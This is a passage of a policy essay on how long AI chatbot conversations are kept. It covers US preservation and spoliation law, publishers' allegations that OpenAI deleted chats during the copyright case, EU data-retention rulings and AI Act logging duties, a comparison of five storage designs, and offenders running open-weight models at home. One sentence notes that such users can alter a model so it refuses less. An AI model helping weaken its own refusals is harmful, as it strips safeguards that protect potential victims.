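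Police can also use the Stored Communications Act to require a company to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and they can renew the request for another 90. If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, police will lose this power over chatbot providers. A provider that reports child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline must preserve the contents of its report for a year.

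If a company lets relevant chats disappear, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits how a judge can respond. The rule applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the chats and nobody can recover them from elsewhere, such as the user's laptop. Suppose a stabbing victim's lawyer writes to a provider on 1 March, and the attacker's temporary chats expire on 20 March because no one thought to pause the deletion schedule. If the loss harms the victim's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as barring the company from claiming that the chats were innocent. But if a manager let the schedule run to keep the chats from the victim, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were damaging, or even decide the whole case against the company. Even gross negligence does not justify those penalties. Destroying records to obstruct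 a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026, which *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes as an escalation of the dispute. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The New York Times sued in December 2023, and kept deleting them after Wang's order. They also say OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the ones originally selected. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to instruct the jury that the full logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically copying their work.

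These are allegations, and no ruling on them appears to be public. They seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement in June 2025 that it was storing the protected chats in a separate secure system. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, well after the general duty had ended, so a judge would need to know when each missing chat disappeared. The harshest remedies also require proof that OpenAI meant to deprive the publishers of evidence. An engineering department that found the order difficult and did too little to comply would be at fault, but would not have had that intent.

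### The limits in European law

The United States has no general law on how long a company may keep a chat. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, but the regulation doesn't set a number of days. A provider could probably defend keeping chats for 30 days for safety checks, and for two years if its staff judged a chat to be a real threat. Seven years for a safety score is harder to defend, because the provider would still have the score after deleting the text a user would need to dispute it.

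Users can also demand erasure. A company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or has to keep it under EU or member-state law. An American judge's order is neither, so OpenAI would have had to argue that it needed millions of Europeans' deleted chats to defend itself in a New York copyright suit. The October 2025 agreement excluded European chats, so OpenAI didn't have to make that argument.

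A European government that wanted providers to keep every log for the police would face a different obstacle in EU case law. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that national laws may not require general and indiscriminate retention, even to fight serious crime. *SpaceNet* (2022) applied this to a German law with retention periods of only four and ten weeks, so shortening the period doesn't make such a law valid.

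The court makes some exceptions, allowing governments to order general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security. They may also require companies to keep the data of particular groups or places, or to preserve existing records once an investigation begins. These cases concerned records of who contacted whom, when and from where. A chat log records what a person said, which is more intrusive, so a law requiring blanket retention of chats would probably be harder to justify. The rulings don't stop a provider from choosing to keep chats for its own purposes, which the GDPR governs.

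The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. These systems must record events automatically while they run, and the duty to keep the logs applies to both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it, for the logs each controls. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants, assessing credit and assisting the police. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

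An ordinary chatbot is not on the Act's list, so the Act would not have required OpenAI to keep either shooter's conversations. An integrator that turns the same model into a hiring tool would be covered, but it would only have to record events that help people trace a fault, which may be much less than a full transcript.

### Five designs compared

Storing text is cheap for a large provider. If each of a billion users produced a megabyte of text a month, two years of it would fill about 24,000 terabytes, which would cost $480,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte per month. OpenAI's engineer told the court in the copyright case that the expense was in retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying old chats. The cost column below therefore mainly covers security, staff and legal work.

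| Design | Proof of the user's intent | Proof of what the provider knew | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long retention of every chat | Best, with the innocent context included | Good | Worst | High, and very high after a breach |
| Short deletion of every chat | Good only if somebody asks in time | Poor, unless staff kept notes | Good | Low |
| Longer retention of flagged chats only | Good for plans the software recognises | Good, since flag and text both survive | Good, except for people flagged by mistake | Moderate |
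| Sealed storage opened by court order | Good but slow | Good on what the software processed | Fair, depending on who holds the key | High |
| Encryption the provider can't read | Only from the user or the business customer | Little more than the alerts | Best | High |

Keeping only flagged chats for longer preserves most of the evidence with little intrusion on other users. In the earlier screening example, retaining flagged chats for two years would preserve conversations from 90% of the users who were planning violence and 0.1% of everyone else.

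If a provider keeps flagged messages for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days, software decides which messages survive, and it selects the most alarming ones. It would keep a novelist's question about poison but not her questions about chapter order. It might never have flagged Phoenix Ikner's question about when the student union was busiest. A provider could partly correct this by keeping the whole conversation that contains a flagged message, along with the messages before and after that conversation, and by letting any user ask it to preserve a log that might clear them. A user under suspicion would then have the same power to stop deletion that the police have. A provider should also delete the text promptly when a reviewer decides that a flag was wrong.

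Sealed storage can preserve innocent context without letting people browse through it, but the protection depends on who holds the key. OpenAI's store of chats from 2025 is sealed only by the company's own rules, so its staff could open it. If a court or an independent body held the key, the company could not open the store, but every request would take time, and police facing an imminent attack would need an emergency procedure. If officers used that procedure for ordinary cases, the protection would gradually weaken. A hacker who stole the key would get all the logs at once.

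If chats are encrypted so that the provider can't read them, the evidence still exists, but someone else holds it. Under OpenAI's new system for businesses, the customer holds the text, so police would take their warrant there. That works if the customer is a bank and the suspect is one of its clerks. But if the customer is itself running a fraud, the offender holds the only copy and can delete it, while OpenAI has just a series of alerts. Whether a provider is willfully blind in choosing this design depends on its reasons, and meeting the needs of hospitals and law firms is a good reason. If sued for negligence over a missed threat, the provider could truthfully say that none of its staff could read the chat, but it would have no text to show that the model refused.

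### Offenders who run their own models

Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it without sending prompts to a provider. No company logs or flags the prompts or closes the account. The user can also alter the model so that it refuses less. Last year's best models are good enough for planning most crimes, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a single home graphics card matched the best models of about a year earlier.

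Some offenders have already moved to offline tools. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, warned in 2023 that people were making such images with freely available software on which nobody could observe them. Organised criminals also pay for secrecy. Before European police broke into the encrypted telephone network EncroChat in 2020, it had around 60,000 customers, who paid well over €1,000 for six months' service.

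Most of the defendants and attackers in the chatbot cases were careless about leaving records. Ikner and Jonathan Rinderknecht left very long logs, and Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after her ban. OpenAI says she talked about switching to a competitor, but that would have left a log on another company's servers. However, these are the people whose chats came to light. Someone who planned a crime on his own machine and wiped it afterwards wouldn't appear in any list of chatbot cases, so we can learn little from these cases about how common such people are.

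Longer storage could lose its benefit if even a modest number of offenders switched to running models on their own machines. On the invented figures above, keeping deleted chats for two years instead of six months raises the number of surviving logs from 85 in 100 to 95. If the longer period led 11 of those 100 offenders to switch, 95% of the remaining 89 logs would survive, or about 85 again. The public would be worse off than before, because the 11 who left would no longer face refusals or review.

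Changing the retention period alone probably wouldn't drive away many offenders. People have known for years that phones record their movements, and most criminals still carry one. News that providers report users to the police is more likely to make a careful offender leave, but it may also frighten off patients and journalists who have nothing to hide from a court. Offenders who switch to running a model on their own computer may still leave evidence, because many programs for doing this save conversations to the hard drive by default. Police with a warrant can find them there if the owner hasn't deleted or encrypted them.
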